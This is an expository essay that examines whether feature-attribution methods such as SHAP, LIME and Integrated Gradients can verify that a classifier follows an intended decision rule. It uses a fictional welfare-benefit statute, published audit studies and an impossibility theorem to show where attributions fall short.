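# Whether feature-attribution methods verify that a model implements the intended decision rule

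## Background: decision rules and feature attribution

Feature-attribution methods assign each input of a machine-learning model a number for its share in the model's output. The best known are SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps. People use them when a model is too large or too complex to interpret directly, often to check that it reaches its decisions for the right reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a doctor who receives a model's diagnosis of flu along with a short list of weighted symptoms. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the lack of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can use their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that researchers have since applied attributions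 to clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis.

A doctor who reads such a list learns something about which symptoms the model uses. She may not learn how the model combines them, such as whether a headache counts equally in every patient or how high a fever must be before it counts. A model could use the right inputs but apply the wrong rule. It is easier to see how far a model's rule can differ from the right one on a task for which somebody has written down the right rule in full.

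### A rule with six conditions

A classifier is a model that takes the description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "eligible" or "not eligible". The description consists of features, which are input variables such as an age, a word in a text or a pixel in an image. Many classifiers first compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and then compare it with a cut-off. The *decision rule* of a classifier is the function that maps every possible input to a decision, including inputs that appear in no data set and that nobody has yet tried. The *intended rule* is the decision rule that the law, a guideline or the designer wants the classifier to apply. *Verifying* that a classifier implements the intended rule means giving grounds to exclude every rule that differs from the intended one on cases that matter.

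For most real tasks nobody can write the intended rule down. Researchers in AI and law have got around this since 1993 with a small fictional statute, which Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) set out in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. It concerns a welfare benefit that covers an elderly person's expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant is eligible if and only if all of the following hold:

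1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the country.
5. The applicant has resources of under £3,000.
6. The applicant lives under 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and 50 miles or more from it if the patient is an out-patient.

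The conditions use twelve features: age, gender, the five contributions (paid or unpaid, one feature each), marriage to the patient, absence, resources, patient type and distance. With ages and distances in whole numbers from 0 to 100 and resources in whole pounds up to £10,000, there are about 52 billion possible applicants, and the rule determines a decision for each of them. An applicant with exactly £3,000 passes the resources condition under Steging and colleagues' wording but fails it under their logical formula, which the list above follows.

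Under condition 6, living close to the hospital helps the spouse of an in-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an out-patient. This is an *interaction*, meaning that one feature's effect depends on the value of another, and a model that adds separate points for each feature cannot reproduce it. Suppose a model awards *a* points if the patient is an in-patient and *b* points if the applicant lives under 50 miles away, and treats the condition as met at *t* points or more. The distant spouse of an out-patient scores zero and must pass, so *t* is zero or less. The distant spouse of an in-patient must fail, so *a* is below *t*. The nearby spouse of an out-patient must also fail, so *b* is below *t*. Then *a* + *b* is below 2*t*, which is no greater than *t*, so the model also fails the nearby spouse of an in-patient, who should pass. Age and gender also interact, but more mildly, because gender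 makes a difference only to applicants aged 60 to 64.

### Right features, wrong rule

One person who qualifies is a woman of 70 who has paid all five contributions, has £1,000 in savings, has not left the country and lives 20 miles from the ward where her husband is an in-patient. There are at least four ways a model could use all twelve features and still get her case, or a similar one, wrong.

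A model can use a feature in the wrong direction. Suppose it follows the statute except that it accepts applicants with resources of £3,000 or more and rejects those with less. It would reject the woman of 70 because she has only £1,000.

A model with a *wrong threshold* uses the feature in the right direction but puts the cutoff at the wrong value. Steging and colleagues report that networks in the 1993 experiment made this error, placing the pensionable age for women at 45. Such a model decides correctly about the woman of 70 and would do so about a woman of 30, but it wrongly accepts a woman of 50 who meets the other five conditions.

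A *wrong combination* uses the right features but combines them with the wrong logic. For example, a model might treat condition 6 as met if the patient is an in-patient *or* the applicant lives under 50 miles away. Consider a 70-year-old man who meets conditions 1 to 5 and lives 10 miles from the clinic that his wife attends as an out-patient. He does not qualify under the statute, but the model accepts him because it treats living nearby as enough.

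An *ignored exception* is harder to define. Statutes often grant something in general and withdraw it in a special circumstance, which here is absence from the country. A model that never used the absence feature would simply be missing an input. A model can instead apply the exception only in some cases, for example by rejecting absent applicants when the patient is an in-patient but disregarding absence when the patient is an out-patient. Suppose a man of 70 has moved across the border and lives 60 miles from the clinic where his wife is an out-patient. If he meets every other condition, this model accepts him, although the statute excludes him for being absent.

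These types of error overlap. A model that requires all five contributions can equally be described as using the wrong threshold on a count or as ignoring the allowance for one missed payment. Either way, an applicant who missed one payment is denied the benefit.

A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output for at least some inputs. By that definition, each of the faulty models relies on all twelve features, as the intended rule does, so a list of the features it relies on would not distinguish a faulty model from the statute. Attribution methods also produce numbers, which have sizes and often signs. How much of a rule these numbers could reveal depends on how the methods compute them.

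### Baselines, gradients and saliency maps

Bilodeau and colleagues define a feature-attribution method broadly, as any function that takes a model, a case and a baseline and returns a number for each feature. The *baseline* is the reference against which the method measures a feature's effect. It can be a single input, such as a black image, or a distribution, such as the training data. A reference is hard to avoid, because saying that an applicant's age raised her score means that it raised the score above what some other age would have given, and someone has to choose that other age. An attribution is *local* if its numbers describe one case and *global* if they are averages over many cases.

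The gradient is the simplest of these methods and does without an explicit baseline, since it compares a case only with its immediate neighbours. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it by way of a linear image classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values. There the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score S:

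```
S(I) ≈ w·I + b,   where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀
```

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. Simonyan and colleagues turned these entries into a *saliency map*, a heat map over the pixels of the image. They computed w in a single backward pass through the network, took absolute values, and kept the largest of the three colour channels for each pixel. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot, but the map does not show whether the change would raise or lower it. The term has since widened, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses it for image attributions in general.

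The gradient can be zero for an input that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this well-known defect with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. A model of the welfare benefit with a sharp pensionable age has the same problem. A small change in age makes no difference for the woman of 70, so the gradient gives her age a score near zero, even though she would have no claim at 50.

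### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also approximates the model near one case with a linear function, but it finds that function by sampling, so the user doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The procedure begins by dividing the case into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words; for an image they are super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME then generates many variants of the case from which randomly chosen parts are missing (deleted words, greyed-out patches) and runs the model on each. Variants that resemble the original count for more: a variant at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. The last step fits a linear function g to the model's outputs f by minimising the weighted squared error

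```
Σ  π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²
```

over the variants. Here π(z) is the weight, z is the variant as the model receives it and z′ is the list of parts present or absent. A limit on the number of parts with a non-zero coefficient, which Ribeiro and colleagues call K, keeps the result short enough to read. The coefficients are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues caution that a fit that is faithful near one case may not be faithful elsewhere, and that features that matter globally may not matter locally, or the reverse. They also note that there may be no faithful linear fit if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and that the choice of parts limits what a fit can explain. For example, no list of patches can explain a model that labels an image "retro" because the whole picture has a sepia tint. For the welfare rule, local fits could correctly give a short distance a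 positive coefficient around the spouse of an in-patient and a negative one around the spouse of an out-patient, but neither fit alone would contain condition 6.

### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

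Write v(S) for the model's average output when only the features in the set S have the values of the case and all the others vary as they do in the baseline. With S empty, v is the average output on the baseline. With S containing every feature, v is the output for the case itself. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

```
φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
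```

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The right-hand bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins the features in S. The left-hand bracket is a probability: if one puts the features in a random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, one reveals the features of the case one at a time, records how far the average output moves when feature i has its turn, and takes the mean over all possible orders.

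For example, a model might return 1 if both of its binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the four input combinations are equally common in the baseline, the average output is 0.25 before either input is known, since one combination in four gives a 1. For the case (1,1), the average rises to 0.5 once one input is known to be 1, and to 1 once both are.

| Order of revealing | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
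|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The two values add up to 0.75, which is the output for the case (1) minus the average output on the baseline (0.25). The attributions for a case always add up to this difference, a property called *completeness*. The table also shows that, because the inputs interact, each one adds 0.25 when it comes first and 0.5 when it completes the pair. Its final score is the mean of the two.

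Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy". They prove that, for a fixed definition of an absent feature, Shapley values are the only attributions of their additive kind that satisfy completeness and two other properties. The first is that an absent feature gets zero. The second is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. LIME with its usual weights violates completeness, consistency or both. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that fix this, which are largest for variants with nearly all or nearly none of the features present. A LIME-style regression with those weights yields the Shapley values, and they named this procedure Kernel SHAP.

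A procedure like this is needed because the formula runs over every subset of the features. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, which is manageable, but exact computation is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Linear models are the exception. If the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). Anyone who knows the inputs and their averages can then use the attributions to recover the weight of every feature that is not at its average.

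The independence condition matters because users of SHAP commonly estimate v(S) by filling in the unrevealed features without regard to the revealed ones. This causes few problems with age if the data contain only adults, but if ages run from 0 to 100, as in the welfare example, it produces implausible cases such as five-year-old spouses with full contribution records. The alternative is to fill in only values that are plausible given the revealed features. Sarpong and Commey point out that, unless the features are independent, the two procedures lead to different Shapley values for the same model and case.

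### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a repair for the flat-spot problem. Where the plain gradient measures the slope at the case alone, Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the case x:

```
IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα
```

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the case. In the earlier one-variable example, with baseline 0 and case 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, completeness also holds in general, with the attributions summing to the difference between the output at the case and the output at x′, rather than an average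 output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the line approximates the integral.

Integrated Gradients attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey apply the method at (1,1) to the product f = x₁x₂, which on binary inputs is again the rule "both must be 1". From the baseline (0,0), each feature gets 0.5. From the baseline (1,0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because x₁ does not change along the path. Including the 0.375 each from evenly distributed inputs, the same model and case now have three different attributions. All three are valid because each compares the case with a different reference.

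Even with the baseline fixed, the choice of method can determine the result. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0,0) and case (1,3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the case, while the Shapley formula splits the credit equally. They regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. In their conclusion, they write that they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network". Bilodeau and colleagues later proved limits on what complete attributions can reveal about a model's behaviour.

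### From one case to many

These methods are all local, but someone checking a decision rule will usually want a summary over many cases. For SHAP, the usual summary is the mean of the absolute values, because positive and negative scores cancel when the data themselves are the baseline. For the rule "both inputs must be 1", the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.375 at (1,1), 0.125 at (1,0), −0.125 at (0,0) and −0.375 at (0,1). The plain mean is zero, which would make the input look irrelevant. The mean of the absolute values is 0.25, and by symmetry it is also 0.25 for x₂.

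Another way to give a global view, proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, is to show the user a small set of representative cases, each with its own local attribution, and let the user generalise from them. SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, applies the Shapley formula to the model's predictive performance instead of its output. A feature's score therefore measures how much it contributes to predicting the correct labels, which can differ from how much it contributes to the model's decisions. For example, a feature that moves many decisions in the wrong direction has a large effect on the output but may have a negative SAGE score.

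## What an attribution shows about which inputs a model uses

Checking whether a model decides for the right reasons usually starts with whether it relies on a given feature at all. Two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different outputs are enough to show that it does, even if neither input occurs in any data set and the feature makes no difference anywhere else. If a cut-off turns the model's score into a decision, the model may rely on a feature for its score but not for any decision.

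Reliance is different from correlation with the output. If half the patients at every distance are in-patients, then half the applicants who live 10 miles away meet condition 6 of the welfare benefit, and so do half of those who live 90 miles away. Distance doesn't correlate with the result, but nobody could apply the condition without knowing the distance. Conversely, if a lender's model uses only the size of a loan, its output will still correlate with the monthly repayment, because large loans have large repayments. Reliance also differs from importance in the world, since a gene can cause a disease without a diagnostic model using it.

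Some attribution methods track the inputs a model reads, while others also credit inputs that are merely correlated with those. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) connects this difference to two ways of filling in unrevealed features when computing Shapley values. Suppose two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common, and the model returns x₁. For the case (1,1), the average output is 0.5 before either input is revealed. If the unrevealed input is filled in without regard to the revealed one, only revealing x₁ changes the average, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. If it is filled in only with values that fit the revealed one, revealing either input determines the other. Whichever is revealed first then gets the whole 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25. This second method is true to the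 data, but it credits x₂, which the model never reads. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and they compare credit risk modelling with biological discovery. When the aim is to check which inputs a model relies on, the credit to x₂ is a false positive.

Under the first procedure, if a model does not rely on a feature, revealing that feature never changes the average, so every term in the Shapley formula is zero. An exact value other than zero therefore proves that the model relies on the feature. But the proof may rest on impossible cases like the five-year-old spouses mentioned earlier, since *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that default Kernel SHAP routinely evaluates such combinations. *ExplainerPFN* proposes a method for people who have no access to the model, which estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone. In the example above,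 such a method could not distinguish a model that returns x₁ from one that returns x₂.

A Shapley value of zero does not prove that a model ignores an input. Suppose a model has two binary inputs, with all four combinations equally likely, and returns 1 at (1,1), 0 at (1,0), 2/3 at (0,1) and 1 at (0,0). At (1,1), revealing x₁ first lowers the average output from 2/3 to 1/2, while revealing it after x₂ raises the average from 5/6 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x₁ has a Shapley value of zero, even though switching x₁ always changes the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction, so more accurate approximations would not fix the problem.

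### The case for attribution as a check

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a feature is to change the feature and run the model again, but somebody has to think of the feature first. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer classifier whose training images come partly from a specialist centre that puts a small timestamp on its X-rays. Anyone who knows about the timestamp can test images with and without it, but for almost any real data set nobody can anticipate every such artefact. An attribution method scores every pixel, all 50,176 of them in a 224 by 224 image, without anyone having to choose a feature first. The person reading the scores doesn't need a written rule for recognising cancer to see that a timestamp shouldn't be part of one.

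*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success of this kind. The researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They identified horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.60% and 80.45%. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag.

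They then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer detected the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model detected a horse. These edits establish that the model relied on the tag, by the definition above. The heatmap showed the researchers where to edit, which was valuable because the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Heatmaps can also reveal that a model ignores an input. In an Atari pinball game, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network with a very high score ignored the flippers because it had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept triggering a scoring switch.

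Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps of the whole data set, a procedure they call Spectral Relevance Analysis. They found that the deep network, which had done well on horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image. Padding is filler that makes a picture square, and around aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Changing how they padded the images strongly affected the output. People had already looked through the heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

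Text classifiers have similar faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", which is part of the post headers. This word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the newsgroups (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the model that did worse on the web pages.

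The husky example from the same paper is more famous but shows less. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty model on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the model answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME attributions for the same images, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without attributions. Because the researchers had planted a single conspicuous fault, the result also doesn't show how often attributions would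 reveal a fault that nobody planted. Researchers have since used attributions to look for unplanted faults, for example in classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

### Attributions as justifying reasons

Some philosophers dispute whether attributions can justify trust in a model at all. Inkeri Koskinen holds that they give scientists no way to check whether an opaque model's classifications are acceptable. Peters replies in *Living with Uncertainty* with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the amyloid plaques, describe her training and cite her record of accuracy. These reasons strongly support her diagnosis, although nobody can inspect the brain process that led to it. Peters argues that the same kind of reasons can support a model's classification. LIME and SHAP can indicate how much a feature such as gender or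 race contributed to an output, which lets people assess whether it "unduly affected" the classification.

Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof and that attributions may be only partly faithful to the model. He recommends combining methods: comparing LIME with SHAP, masking the highlighted features, generating counterfactual cases, and adding noise. Masking or changing a feature is a stronger check than comparing attribution methods, because it directly tests whether the model relies on that feature, whereas two methods may agree because they share a defect.

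The word "unduly" raises a further difficulty. An attribution gives the size of gender's effect on a decision, but whether that effect is undue depends on the rule. Under the welfare statute, gender should affect the decision for an applicant of 62 but not for an applicant of 70. Peters's argument works well for a rule that forbids any use of gender, provided the attribution is accurate. If the rule permits gender in some cases, the reader has to know which cases those are and whether the model uses gender only in those cases.

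### Do attributions reflect the model?

An attribution can be evidence about a model only if it depends on that model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several image methods for this dependence in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training data, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should give very different maps in both tests.

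The plain gradient passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, and so did GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers they randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided BackProp's maps by GradCAM's, failed in the same way. The unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. Edges often coincide with the outline of the object, so a person would find such a map plausible whatever the network had learned.

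The signs of Integrated Gradients' attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after much more of the network had been randomized. Someone who looked only at the absolute values could mistake a randomized network's map for a working network's. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a method is informative, because a method that produced a new meaningless pattern for every set of weights would pass too.

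Zhou and colleagues set a harder test by training models to rely on features they knew in advance. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves carried no information about the labels. Then they altered the images in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness. A network could do well only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region.

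None of the five methods tested (Gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% there. Requiring all of the attribution is a strict standard, since a person might well notice a watermark that received much less. But the methods also tended to do worse on images *without* the watermark, where its absence was the reason for the decision. In those images, attribution that belongs to an empty corner can fall on the bird, and a reader could conclude that the network used the plumage.

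A similar test on beer reviews used attention weights, which are numbers inside some language models that people often read as attributions. The only clue to the label was whether the articles in the review were "the" or "a". The model was over 97% accurate, but it put just 8.6% of its attention on the articles, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before inspecting the real model, by training one that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether their chosen method finds it.

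These failures are mostly misses, but false alarms are a greater threat to the use of attribution for catching bad models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found both in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know what artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown artefacts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. The disagreement is about how well attributions help users find artefacts. Once a user has found a suspected artefact, anyone with access to the model can determine whether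 the model relies on it by editing the input.

### Correlated features

Correlation between features can also make attribution methods rank them wrongly. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) simulated 50,000 rows of data with 50 features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four types of model and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, 500 times over. When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights. When they were mildly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

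Cickovic and Serafino's experiment doesn't quite establish their conclusion that attributions obscure what drives a model's behaviour, because they compared the attribution rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with how the models used the features. A model can learn to rely on a feature that is merely correlated with an important one. An attribution that correctly showed this reliance would still have counted as an error in the simulation. The result is a good reason not to read attributions as facts about the world, but it is ambiguous evidence about whether they show which features a model relies on.

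A short proof also shows that no ranking of correlated features can order every pair of features, hold for equally accurate models that rely on different features, and be faithful to each model. Suppose loan size and monthly repayment are nearly interchangeable, and two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on loan size and the other mainly on repayment. A faithful ranking puts loan size on top for the first model and repayment on top for the second, so no single ranking can order the two features and be faithful to both models. The argument is valid wherever two such models exist. But an auditor of one deployed model doesn't need a ranking that also fits the other model, and the proof doesn't rule out an attribution that is correct for the deployed one. The auditor can't, however, assume the attribution will still hold after the model is retrained, even if its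 accuracy is unchanged.

### Refuting and verifying

If an attribution is accurate and someone has confirmed it by editing inputs, what we can conclude from it depends on whether the intended rule allows the feature it highlights.

If the intended rule forbids a feature that the model uses, there are two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different decisions from the model. The rule gives both the same decision, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them and does not implement the rule. This argument requires only the clause of the rule that excludes the feature. It applies to the horse classifier, since no acceptable rule for recognising horses would classify a car as a horse because someone added a tag.

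If an attribution shows that a model uses a feature the intended rule allows, that is only weak evidence that the model implements the rule. With two binary inputs and a binary output, there are 16 possible decision rules, and 10 of them rely on both inputs. With three inputs, 218 of the 256 possible rules rely on all three, and with four, 64,594 of 65,536 rely on all four. Learning that a model relies on every permitted input therefore excludes a smaller share of the possible rules as inputs are added. The sizes and signs of attributions might rule out more of them, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that common methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour.

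Finding no attribution to a forbidden feature is weaker evidence than finding some. The model may use the feature only in cases that nobody examined, as in the padded aeroplane example. It may also reach the same result through other inputs. Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card controversy of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input and so could not receive an attribution score.

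Low scores for a *required* feature are just as easy to misread. Consider gender in condition 1 of the welfare benefit, for an applicant aged 84. At that age gender makes no difference, so it ought to score near zero. Suppose that the baseline contains all ages from 0 to 100 and both genders in equal numbers. A model that applies condition 1 correctly then has an average output of 0.381 and the following Shapley values:

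| Applicant | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 84 | 0.606 | 0.012 |
| Woman of 62 | 0.356 | 0.262 |
| Man of 62 | −0.119 | −0.262 |

Gender scores 0.012 instead of zero for the woman of 84 because the baseline includes people in their early sixties, for whom being a woman helps. A faulty model that sets the pensionable age at 65 for everybody would give her gender a score of exactly zero, and the sampling error of an approximate method could easily hide the difference. Averaging over all applicants doesn't help much. For the correct model, the mean absolute value is 0.025 for gender and 0.459 for age, so gender would come far down a ranked list even though it decides the outcome for everyone between 60 and 64. An auditor who concluded from the low score at 84 that the model ignored gender would be wrong about the correct model. The low score is right for this applicant, but it gives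 the auditor no grounds yet for preferring the correct model to the faulty one, which turns away every woman from 60 to 64.

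## Why the same attribution fits different rules

For a woman of 84, the correct pension rule and the rule that sets the age at 65 for everybody give gender scores that are 0.012 apart. An exact computation would reveal that difference. Other pairs of rules receive exactly the same scores, and for them greater precision is no help. The case against verifying a rule by attribution rests on such pairs:

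1. To verify that a model implements the intended rule, one has to exclude every materially different rule that the model may have learned.
2. Some of those rules would receive the same attribution as the intended rule.
3. Nothing else in the attribution excludes them.

Evidence verifies that a model implements the intended rule only if it excludes the materially different rules the model may have learned. These are rules that training could have produced and that decide differently from the intended rule on cases that matter. This requirement follows more or less directly from the definition of "verify". An attribution that fits both the intended rule and such a rival therefore does not verify that the model implements the intended one. The argument mainly needs to show that rival rules with the same attribution exist and that a model might really implement one.

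### One score, many age rules

Suppose a benefit depends on age alone and baseline ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The intended rule accepts everyone aged 60 or over, which is 40% of the baseline, so its average output is 0.4. The rule outputs 1 for an 84-year-old. Because age is the only feature, its SHAP value must be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 by completeness.

A faulty model might instead accept everyone under 20 and everyone 80 or over. It would also accept the 84-year-old and 40% of the baseline, so her age would again score 0.6. Yet the two rules would disagree about everyone under 20 and everyone from 60 to 79, who make up 40% of all applicants.

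Averaging over many cases doesn't distinguish the two rules either. Under both, age scores 0.6 for each accepted applicant and −0.4 for each refused one, so the mean absolute value is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

The score shows what share of the baseline the model accepts, but not which ages make up that share. There are 2⁹⁹ rules, or about 6 × 10²⁹, that accept an 84-year-old if ages are whole years from 0 to 99. A score of 0.6 is possible only for rules that accept exactly 40 of the hundred ages, which excludes more than 99% of them but still leaves about 5 × 10²⁷.

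Other methods have the same problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method satisfies completeness for a single baseline input and gives zero to unused features, then in a model that uses only one feature, that feature's score must be the output for the case minus the output at the baseline. With a baseline age of 50, the 84-year-old therefore scores 1 under both rules. With a baseline age of 10, she scores 1 under the intended rule and 0 under the faulty one. That baseline distinguishes these two rules, but it would not distinguish "60 or over" from "80 or over", which both give her a score of 1.

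### Swapping the pension ages

The faulty age rule is an odd one for a model to learn. A more ordinary mistake is to mix up two codes in the data, so that the model swaps the pension ages for women and men. The correct rule accepts women from 60 and men from 65, and the swapped rule reverses these ages. This example uses only condition 1 of the welfare benefit and assumes that genders are evenly split and independent of age. The table treats age as continuous, so its figures differ slightly from the earlier ones for whole years.

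| | Correct rule | Swapped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value, age | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Mean absolute value, gender | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Woman of 84, score for age | 0.6125 | 0.6375 |
| Woman of 84, score for gender | +0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| Woman of 62 | accepted | refused |
| Man of 62 | refused | accepted |

The first two rows show what a global bar chart of SHAP values would show, and they are the same for both rules. They must match because swapping "man" and "woman" turns one rule into the other without changing the baseline. An auditor who sees only the chart cannot tell the correct model from one that rejects every woman between 60 and 65 and pays every man of that age.

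The local scores differ, but at 84 the difference is again small enough that sampling error could hide it, and the auditor would have to know that the right score is slightly positive rather than zero. At 62 the difference is much easier to see (+0.2625 against −0.2625), but the decision there already reveals the fault.

### The impossibility theorem

Both examples use hand-picked rules, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test about the model.

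A tester considers two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a particular case. For example, the null hypothesis might be that a small increase in a feature would not raise the output, and the alternative that it would. A refused applicant wants to know which is true when she asks what to change. Another pair of hypotheses concerns whether the output depends on a suspect feature at all near the case. After seeing the attribution, the tester either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps it, and may make this decision partly at random.

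Two numbers describe how good the test is. Its *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Its *specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models in some class that fit the hypothesis in question. A tester who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*. The theorem is that no test based on the attribution can do better than this:

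```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

In the worst case, a test that catches 90% of the models with a given behaviour also flags models without it at least 90% of the time.

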